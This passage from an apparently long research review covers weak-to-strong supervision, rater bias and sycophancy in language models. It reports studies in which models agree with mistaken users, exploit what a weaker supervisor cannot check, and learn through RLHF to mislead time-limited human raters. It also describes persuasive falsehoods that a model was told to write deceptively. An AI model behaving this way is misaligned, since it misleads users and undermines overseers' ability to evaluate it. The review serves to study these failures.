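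The experiments compared the shares of men and women that a model predicted to have a high income. If those shares were 20% and 15%, for example, the gap would be 5 percentage points. Without any steps to improve fairness, the gap was about the same for the student as for its supervisor. The researchers then retrained the supervisor with a penalty for predictions that correlate with sex. This made both the supervisor and the student trained on its labels fairer, but the student was still no fairer than the supervisor. So the student copied the disparity in the labels, whether it was large or small. The results were similar with supervisors of 70 million parameters and students of up to 6.9 billion.

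The student became fairer than its supervisor only when the penalty was also applied to the student. Across the whole experiment, the penalties reduced the difference by up to 3 points, or 60%, which implies an initial difference of about 5 points.

The student can learn the disparity because each record states the person's sex, but the disparity is not necessarily an error. If more men than women in the data really earned over $50,000, even a perfect predictor would predict high incomes for more men than women. A student that corrected all of its supervisor's mistakes could then be no fairer than the supervisor, or less fair. More knowledge helps a student avoid copying factually wrong labels, but it does not make the student depart from labels that accurately reflect an unequal society.

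Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested the models on text altered to mislead them. An ordinary supervisor was right on 71% of these inputs, and its student did better. After special training, the supervisor reached 78%. The student improved too but no longer beat its supervisor.

### When training goals conflict

Developers usually train a model towards several goals at once. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024), Yang, Shen and colleagues asked where a student makes new mistakes when a second goal conflicts with what its supervisor is teaching. The supervisor trained the student to prefer harmless replies. The smallest supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model, and students had up to 7 billion parameters in the main experiments.

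Each student went through three versions of training:

1. In the version without conflict, the student learned only from the supervisor's 4,000 harmlessness labels.
2. In the explicit conflict, the student also received a reward for preferring the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way.
3. In the implicit conflict, the student also learned from 4,000 comparisons that favoured helpful replies.

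Yang and colleagues counted the test questions that the student answered correctly without the conflict but incorrectly with it. They then checked which of these questions each model "knew". A model knew a question if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. Their deception score is

lost answers that the student knew and the supervisor did not / all lost answers.

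If the conflict caused the student to lose 40 correct answers, and 12 of them were on questions only the student could answer, the score would be 0.3. When the models served as reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores rose as the student became more capable or the supervisor became less capable. The pattern was similar in preference training, where the student was trained only on which reply the supervisor preferred, not on the supervisor's confidence.

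The researchers interpret this as a sign that strong models may detect what their supervisors don't know and sacrifice performance there. The score measures only where the student's lost answers fall, not how often the student is wrong or whether it intends to be. A more capable student knows the answers to more questions whose answers its supervisor doesn't know, so more of its lost answers will fall among them by chance. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions, especially in the explicit conflict.

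Another explanation doesn't require the student to know anything about its supervisor. Every question the supervisor gets wrong counts as one it doesn't know, so the labels on similar questions are often wrong or uncertain. This gives the student less reason to keep the right answer, so a conflicting goal can change its answer more easily. The researchers tested this by training students only on correct, confident labels. The deception score did not fall, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. But this filtering also removes most examples of the questions the supervisor doesn't know, so the training data again has little to protect the student's answers to them.

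In the case of sycophancy, the second goal might be user satisfaction. A supervisor that checks facts would keep the student accurate on questions the supervisor can judge, but the goal of user satisfaction would have more influence on the student's other answers. The harmlessness experiment makes this plausible, but it did not measure agreement with users.

### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

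Yang and colleagues defined knowledge by the answers of models trained on correct labels, so their score doesn't show how confident the student was in its mistakes. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured that confidence directly, using Llama models and two sets of human comparisons about harmlessness, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained a supervisor on one third of the data, had it label another third for the student, and tested on the rest.

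Each model was trained either by fine-tuning it to imitate the preferred replies or by using reinforcement learning to optimize it against a reward model. The supervisor's reward model was trained on human preferences, and the student's was trained on the supervisor's labels.

For each pair of replies in the test set, the researchers calculated a model's confidence in the reply that people preferred:

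confidence = σ(average log-probability per token of the preferred reply − the same average for the other reply).

A student counted as confidently wrong if its confidence was below 0.25, meaning it gave each token (a word or part of a word) of the worse reply, on average, roughly three times as much probability as each token of the better one. The supervisor counted as unsure if its confidence was between 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives the share of the student's mistakes that met both conditions.

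| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

These percentages are shares of mistakes, so the student was confidently wrong on less than 45.7% of the test set. A "mistake" here means a disagreement with human raters, who may themselves have been wrong.

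Students trained by reinforcement learning had a higher rate than fine-tuned students in all four comparisons with the same dataset and type of supervisor. This is consistent with stronger optimization pushing a student further in a direction that its supervisor only slightly favoured. The effect of the supervisor's training depended on the dataset. Among students trained by reinforcement learning, the highest rate on PKU-SafeRLHF came with a supervisor trained by reinforcement learning, and the highest rate on HH-RLHF came with a fine-tuned supervisor.

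Osooli and colleagues found that the rate rose with the variance of the student's scores. The rank correlation was 0.93 across the eight combinations and 0.89 without the most extreme one. They suggest high variance could serve as an early warning. But part of this correlation probably follows from the definitions, because a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong, however many mistakes it makes. The low rates for fine-tuned students may therefore reflect scores that were close together rather than good handling of the supervisor's weak spots. Eight combinations are also too few to separate these effects.

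The same paper proves a limit on the student's error that allows for this kind of failure:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)².

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit between the two models is 2, the student's error could be as high as 13.3. The theorem of Charikar and colleagues gave a limit of 3 for the same numbers, because it assumes that the set of possible students is convex and includes the truth. Without such assumptions, a student that disagrees with its supervisor can be making new mistakes as easily as correcting old ones.

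### When one model's outputs train the next

Developers can also use a student to supervise another model, and a bias could grow, persist or fade along such a chain. In the earlier example, the rater sides with 60% of mistaken users. If each model learns only from the answers of the one before, the rate stays at 60% when every model samples from the probabilities it has learned, but is 100% from the first generation on when every model gives its most probable answer.

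Sharpening the probabilities by squaring them, as in the earlier example, gives a more gradual change. A bias rate that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 31%, 16% and then 4%. The same procedure can therefore amplify a bias that is slightly more common than the right answer and remove one that is slightly less common. Real models also have their own knowledge, which could correct a bias at any step.

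Yang and colleagues had a weak model supervise a more capable intermediate one, which then supervised the still more capable Mistral-7B. Mistral was more accurate than when it learned from the weak model directly, and its deception scores were consistently lower, though still well above zero. They suggest this was probably because the intermediate model knew the answers to some questions that the weak one didn't. The experiment didn't track a particular bias from one model to the next, so it doesn't show whether any single bias faded.

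An extra model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that leading models are becoming more similar, which makes this less likely. Their training runs covered a single step from a weaker supervisor to a stronger student, so the results don't show how a bias changes over several generations.

Some traits can pass between models even when the training data don't appear to contain them. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, a teacher model was told to be obsessed with cats and then wrote sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes began naming cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

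The teacher in such experiments is normally a copy of the student with an added instruction or some extra training, so the student is not the stronger model. The effect also seems to depend on this similarity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer in both directions between Qwen and OLMo models of about the same size. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked tigers, Qwen named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4% before training. The largest increase among the six combinations of animal and direction was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and the researchers conclude that transfer between the two models does not occur. The cause of the effect is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

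A teacher can also pass on a preference through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judged the student's replies but wrote nothing that the student saw, and the student still acquired the judge's preference. The paper explains this with a covariance, much as Shapira and colleagues do for sycophancy. The student acquires the preference if replies that would move it towards that preference tend to score higher. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but came from a different model or had learned it from different data.

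A weak supervisor from another model family therefore seems unlikely to pass on a bias through unrelated data. But the stronger model can learn sycophancy directly, because the training data contains both the user's claim and the supervisor's endorsement of it.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through longer chains, in which successive generations of models were trained on one another's outputs. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing also got worse. The researchers measured how far each student had moved from the base model it shared with its teachers, so the chains consisted of similar models rather than increasingly capable ones.

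Tracking only the original trait could miss some of what a student learns. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers a preference for one of 30 colours and found that students often became more likely to name related colours too. A bias could therefore seem to fade along a chain of teachers and students while a related bias becomes more common.

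## Experiments with human raters

Small models can stand in for weak supervisors, but their mistakes may not resemble people's. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether human raters favour responses that agree with mistaken users, and whether a model trained on the raters' choices learns to agree with such users too. Their paper became the standard reference on the subject.

### Which replies raters prefer

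The researchers drew 15,000 pairs of replies from the part of HH-RLHF in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworker's choice:

P(reply A preferred to reply B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a given feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is that feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

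Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features in every version of the analysis, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted more. With everything else equal, no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs would be preferred at most about 56% of the time. Strong optimization could still amplify this small effect. Under the ideal formula for RLHF, a consistent 56% preference moves a model from 30% agreement to 59% at β = 5.

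But the regression does not show that raters prefer agreement with false claims. Truthfulness was a separate feature, and it also made a reply more likely to win. When the user is wrong, a reply that agrees is favored for matching the user's beliefs but penalized for being less truthful. "Beliefs" also included the user's preferences, so offering a vegetarian recipe to a vegetarian would count as a match.

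### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues used their list of 266 misconceptions to test what happens when agreement and truth conflict. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. The claim that there is no gravity on the International Space Station is at level seven.

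For each misconception, an Anthropic model wrote one paragraph refuting it and another defending it. To make the false paragraph highly persuasive, the researchers told the model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

Five crowdworkers then compared each pair, making 1,330 judgements in all. They saw the prompt and both replies, and had to choose the better reply without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Similarly, Claude 2's reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

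The same reward model preferred the falsehood 95% of the time when the truthful reply was a single sentence such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." This is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the false reply came with a full explanation and the truthful one had none.

The researchers optimized the falsehoods to persuade, so these results don't measure how often raters reward sycophancy in ordinary data. They do suggest that raters err systematically, and more often on claims that sound plausible. Taking a majority vote among several raters makes the labels more accurate on misconceptions that fool fewer than half of people, but less accurate on those that fool more than half. If each of five raters independently prefers a falsehood 40% of the time, the majority prefers it 32% of the time. If each prefers it 60% of the time, the majority prefers it 68% of the time.

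### What optimization did to each kind of sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues also tracked three measures of sycophancy as they optimized replies:

- Feedback sycophancy is how much more favourable a model's comments on a text are when the user likes the text than when the user dislikes it.
- Answer sycophancy is how far a user's suggestion about the answer to a factual question changes the model's accuracy.
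- Mimicry sycophancy is how often a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem without naming the real poet.

The researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3, a method called best-of-N sampling. They also tracked the measures during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an earlier 52-billion-parameter model, which was trained with a different reward model.

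| | Feedback | Answer | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Claude 2 reward model | No fall reported | Fell | Fell |
| Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Rose | No rise reported | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning, 52-billion-parameter model | Rose | Rose | No clear trend |

Mimicry fell in the first row and rose in the second, although the reward model was the same. The starting model, prompts and optimization method all differed, so raters' preferences alone can't determine whether sycophancy rises. Only feedback sycophancy rose in both reinforcement-learning runs, possibly because a comment on someone's argument can be too kind without containing a clear factual error.

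In a harder test, the researchers applied best-of-N sampling to a model they had told to be sycophantic. Selecting with the Claude 2 reward model made the replies more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic even with N = 4,096. A perfect selector, which picks a truthful reply whenever there is one, would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model therefore chose a sycophantic reply in about two-thirds of the cases where a truthful one was available.

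Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it, but Claude 2's did not. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy through every checkpoint of fully open training pipelines and concludes that most of it arises in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers, with preference training playing a secondary role. This conclusion is compatible with RLHF amplifying sycophancy to some extent.

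### Raters with a time limit

If a model learns the faults in the human judgements it is trained on, raters should find its mistakes harder to spot after RLHF than before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to judge whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether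 an output came from before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

The models had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated their raters, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

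| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in true correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

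The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the worst case, raters did worse than random guessing.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters on the reading task and for 90% on the programming task, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. Raters did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

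Users stated no opinions in these tasks, so the experiment did not measure sycophancy. It did find amplification, since the model gave more wrong answers that satisfied the judge than it had before RLHF. The raters who were misled had not supplied the training judgements, so what the model learned also worked on other people.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training but rewarded the model only for a right answer or a program that passed every test. Raters judged the results on 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the main result, and the flaws in the original reward probably account for most of it.

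The programming half of this comparison is more convincing, because raters there became more confident and better calibrated. On the reading task, the correct reward depended only on the final choice, so the model had no incentive to improve its arguments. The arguments remained unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure, which the study counted as disagreeing with the model. Part of the apparent protection therefore came from poor arguments.

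The researchers held raters' ability and time limits constant, and note that more or less capable raters might give different results. Their two rewards for the reading task allow a rough comparison of rating conditions. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward assessed whether answers were right and had no time limit, while the general reward was trained on the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, who picked the reply they thought better. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by almost the same amount with both, 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and 23.5 with the general one. Careful judgements may therefore offer less protection than hoped. But the task-specific reward model also had far less data (8,525 judgements, compared with 38,716 comparisons), which could have hidden any benefit from more careful rating.

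### Courtesy and shared beliefs

Shapira and colleagues describe two reasons raters might favour replies that agree with the user. One is a kind of courtesy, in which raters pick the more supportive or face-saving reply even if they don't share the user's belief. The other, which they call self-agreement, occurs when raters have the same misconception as the user and pick the reply that matches it.

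In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers chose corrections less reliably on harder misconceptions. A preference for replies that match the rater's own beliefs would produce this pattern if more raters believed the harder misconceptions. Ignorance would also produce it, because a rater with no opinion may believe whichever reply argues better. Courtesy alone would not obviously do so, since supporting a user is just as polite when the claim is easy to refute. Asking raters what they believed before showing them the replies would help distinguish these explanations.

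Courtesy could also work indirectly, if raters reward a warm manner and the model becomes more agreeable as a side effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found, without using raters, that fine-tuning models to be warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. Warmth may not be the whole explanation, because in Sharma and colleagues' regression, matching the user's beliefs still predicted preference when empathy, friendliness and politeness were included as separate features.

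If raters favor replies that agree with their own beliefs, the effect should be strongest when they also wrote the prompt, because someone who states a misconception usually believes it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but do not test, that such "author-coupled" ratings produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than ratings by other people.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose raters who share a user's misconception choose a reply that agrees with it over one that corrects it 80% of the time, and other raters do so 30% of the time. If users who hold the misconception rate the replies themselves, the agreeing reply wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters do it and one in five shares the misconception, the agreeing reply wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%. A reward model trained on the users' ratings would then favour agreement,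 while one trained on the independent ratings would favour correction.

By this reasoning, Sharma and colleagues' experiment may understate the problem, because their crowdworkers judged replies to claims that someone else had supposedly made. The researchers expected this to make the feedback more reliable.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena rate replies to prompts they wrote themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets and found that these visitors had the strongest preference for agreement with false moral or interpersonal claims. This result fits the conjecture but does not test it, because the datasets also differ in their raters, topics and models. A proper test would give the same pairs of replies to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters, then train a reward model on each set of choices.

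### Ratings from users themselves

Developers can also collect ratings from people as they use a chatbot, which makes nearly all the feedback author-coupled. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 and partly blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Controlled studies have measured what users prefer, which is the first half of this process.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, on average, than other replies. The difference was the same whether they judged hypothetical exchanges or talked to the model themselves.

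In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. If the other two had split the rest equally, the sycophantic assistant would win about 71% of head-to-head comparisons with either of them, a stronger preference than the 60% in the earlier example.

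Participants who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it was objective. An overall satisfaction rating would combine these judgements into one number, so a reward model trained on it could not distinguish users who felt understood from users who received good advice. Both studies define sycophancy broadly enough to include emotional support, so their figures do not measure how often people prefer false claims.

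Users may have trouble noticing how this preference harms them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared versions of an assistant with instructions to be more or less sycophantic. The more sycophantic versions were less accurate when users pressured them, but did about equally well on tests of general knowledge. A user who checked such an assistant with only a few neutral questions would therefore find little wrong with it.

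None of these studies trained a model on the ratings. They show that users' ratings would probably favour sycophantic replies in similar settings, but not how much of that preference a reward model would learn or how much optimization would amplify it. Both would depend partly on what else users reward. If users also penalize errors they discover later, delayed ratings could favour agreement less than immediate ones.

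### Raters under strain

The same person may also judge differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper, proposes that sustained stress or distressing material may change what raters reward. It suggests that raters under strain may come to prefer replies that validate feelings immediately and delay practical advice, whether or not the user has stated a belief.

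The paper models the effect with a simple mixture:

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ,

where p₀ is the chance that an unstrained rater chooses a given reply, f is the share of judgements that raters make under strain, and δ is how much strain changes that chance. If strain affects 20% of judgements and raises the chance by 15 percentage points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. More ratings under the same conditions don't reduce this shift.

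Raters who work for the same company on the same material may also make similar errors. For groups of n raters whose judgements have correlation ρ within a group, the paper uses a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With groups of 200 and a within-group correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

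All these values are illustrative. The paper contains no data from raters, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people who compare chatbot replies. It offers a hypothesis and a method for auditing models. The method uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measures features such as how early validation appears in a reply and how much advice follows. If strain has affected a model, these features should be most pronounced on the distressing prompts and close to normal on the neutral ones.

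The paper also describes a planned pilot study of three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The pilot would check whether the measures are reliable, but it couldn't establish that strained raters caused any pattern it found, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3 and the pattern could have come from that model. Testing the cause would require either an experiment that varied raters' working conditions or records of what individual raters saw and chose over time, which companies keep private.

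### Separating the raters from the rest of the training

A chatbot may become more sycophantic after RLHF because raters preferred agreement, because the reward model generalized incorrectly from raters' sound choices, or because optimization amplified a slight preference. Shapira and colleagues note that most earlier evidence was observational and did not separate the effects of the learned reward, the optimization method, and the interaction between them.

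Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers and a reward model judge the same pairs of falsehoods and corrections, which came close to separating the raters' errors from the model's. But the reward model had not learned from these crowdworkers' judgements. Its preference for some of the falsehoods could therefore come from the human or AI judgements it learned from, or from a mistake in generalizing from them.

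Wen and colleagues' correct reward replaced both the human judgements and the reward model trained on them, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two was at fault. In the programming task, the reward used no human judgement, so an incomplete check was enough to produce the effect. Still, errors peculiar to a reward model would have raised its scores without making people more likely to approve wrong answers. People did approve more wrong answers, so people share at least some of the weaknesses that the language model exploited.

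Varying one stage at a time would show more clearly how much each stage contributes. Researchers could collect raters' choices on a fixed set of replies, then train three otherwise identical reward models, one on those choices, one on correct labels, and one on correct labels with as many random errors as the raters made. The first and third models would learn from the same number of mistakes, so any difference between them would come from the pattern of the raters' mistakes. Comparing each reward model's choices on new pairs with new labels from the source it was trained on would reveal errors in generalization. Optimizing the same chatbot against each reward model, at several levels of optimization pressure, would measure how much the final stage adds.

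## Measurements of released models

Outsiders can rarely vary how a company trains its chatbot, so most measurements of sycophancy compare finished models. These comparisons can show that one model agrees with mistaken users more often than another, but seldom why, because models that differ in size or age usually also differ in their training text, raters and any training against sycophancy. A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, which gives better evidence about what causes the differences.

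### Early findings on size

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave the first evidence that larger models are more sycophantic. In their test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two answers to a question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues recount, larger models more often chose the answer the user preferred.

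Wei and colleagues found the same trend in Google's PaLM models in 2023. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased how often the models agreed with users by 19.8%, and going from 62 to 540 billion increased it by another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, increased it in every model. The larger base models already agreed with users, so RLHF could not have caused all of the effect.

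Later papers give conflicting accounts of Perez and colleagues' result on RLHF. Wei and colleagues write that RLHF increased sycophancy in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, write that large pretrained models already agreed with users and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. When Sharma and colleagues tracked a 52-billion-parameter model from Perez and colleagues' study through reinforcement learning, two of their three measures of sycophancy rose. The result for pretrained models may not apply to other models. According to Yao and colleagues, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found them very slightly sycophantic at most.

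The test questions have no agreed right answer, so a model that matched the user's politics was not necessarily wrong. A larger model's extra knowledge also gives it little basis for disagreeing with the user on such questions. The early results therefore don't show whether larger models are more likely to agree with a false factual claim, such as that there is no gravity on the space station.

### Size and factual questions

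*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,600 factual questions, each with a one-word or short-phrase answer. The smallest model had 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones included Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers asked each question with no suggestion from the user, with a correct suggestion, and with a wrong one. They worded the suggestions in 21 ways.

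When a user suggested a wrong answer to questions the models had answered correctly on their own, the models answered incorrectly about 20% of the time on average. This sycophancy rate fell as models grew, mostly between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and then levelled off. Larger models were no better at recovering from their own mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer.

Part of the larger models' advantage probably comes from knowing more, which makes more questions easy for them. On geography questions that none of three reference models could answer alone, the average sycophancy rate was 43%, compared with 11% on those that all three could answer. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that confidence protects a model from amplification.

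The wording of a suggestion can undo much of this resistance. When the prompt presented the wrong answer as one that the user and the model shared ("We think the answer is X"), accuracy across the models averaged 28%, down from 57% with no suggestion. The next most effective wording, an unnamed expert's opinion, lowered accuracy by 16 points. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the "we" wording may come partly from models continuing a scenario in which they had already agreed with the user.

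Other recent comparisons show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) ranked 17 models and found average sycophancy rates of 40% for Mistral, 35% for Qwen and 30% for Gemma, all open families, compared with 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. Among the 12 models with scores on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), those with higher scores tended to be less sycophantic. This is striking because the scores come from votes by visitors, who often preferred replies that agreed with them. However, the highest-scoring models also tend to come from companies that can afford more training against sycophancy, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

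*SyPS* (2026) measured how much a model's answers change with social cues in the prompt. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so size alone explained little of the variation.

Capability can also make a wrong suggestion easier to follow. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave two models wrong hints on 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 followed eight of the hints and GPT-3.5 followed none, although GPT-3.5 followed 24 to 32% on an easier set. The paper's explanation is that a model must be fairly capable to invent plausible steps from its own working to the suggested number. The sample is small, and GPT-5.1 still solved 76% of the hard problems, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5.

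The upward trend of 2022 and 2023 therefore no longer holds generally. Shapira and colleagues still write that sycophancy tends to rise with model size, but two of the three studies they cite are Perez's and Wei's. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that the trend depends on the setting, and that differences in model family, preference data and test design could explain some of it.

### Newer generations

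Two studies of released models found no steady decline in sycophancy from older to newer models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise and fall were statistically reliable but modest, and 3.0 did not differ reliably from 2.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted many companies' models by release date. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 is small and could be due to chance.

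*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that, in the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 pushed back more and was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, though ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Such results can go out of date quickly. When tested through OpenAI's API, an August version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, while the October version showed roughly the reverse.

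Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in conversations with a simulated user, who sent five messages and adapted each one to the model's last reply. In one example, the user is a team lead who insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model fails if it accepts this only because the user keeps insisting, or if it refuses to change its view after the user produces a verified admission. Another language model scored the conversations separately for sycophancy and for how well the replies acknowledged what the user had shared.

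Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in to the user. When the researchers told them to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold and dismissive. The researchers built two versions of each scenario and, if a separate model failed on only one, kept that one, so the failure rates don't estimate how often these failures happen in ordinary use. The results do show that sycophancy under pressure was still a problem in 2026.

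### Which stage of training adds sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* followed three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through training. The table shows three measures at each stage. The factual measure is how often a model abandoned a correct mathematical or medical answer when given up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The opinion measure is the test of Perez and colleagues, where 50% is neutral. The social measure averages several habits in giving advice, such as validating the user and accepting their framing.

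| Measure | Model | Base | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
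| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

From base to final model, factual sycophancy fell while the other two kinds rose. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, so raters' preferences don't directly explain it.

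These results don't rule out raters as a source of the sycophancy. Other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had probably been through preference training. A preference for agreement could therefore have passed from one company's raters to another company's model through the example answers. The base models' factual scores are also less certain, because base models often gave malformed replies that the researchers had to filter out.

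Yao and colleagues separated how much a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and measured

lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it.

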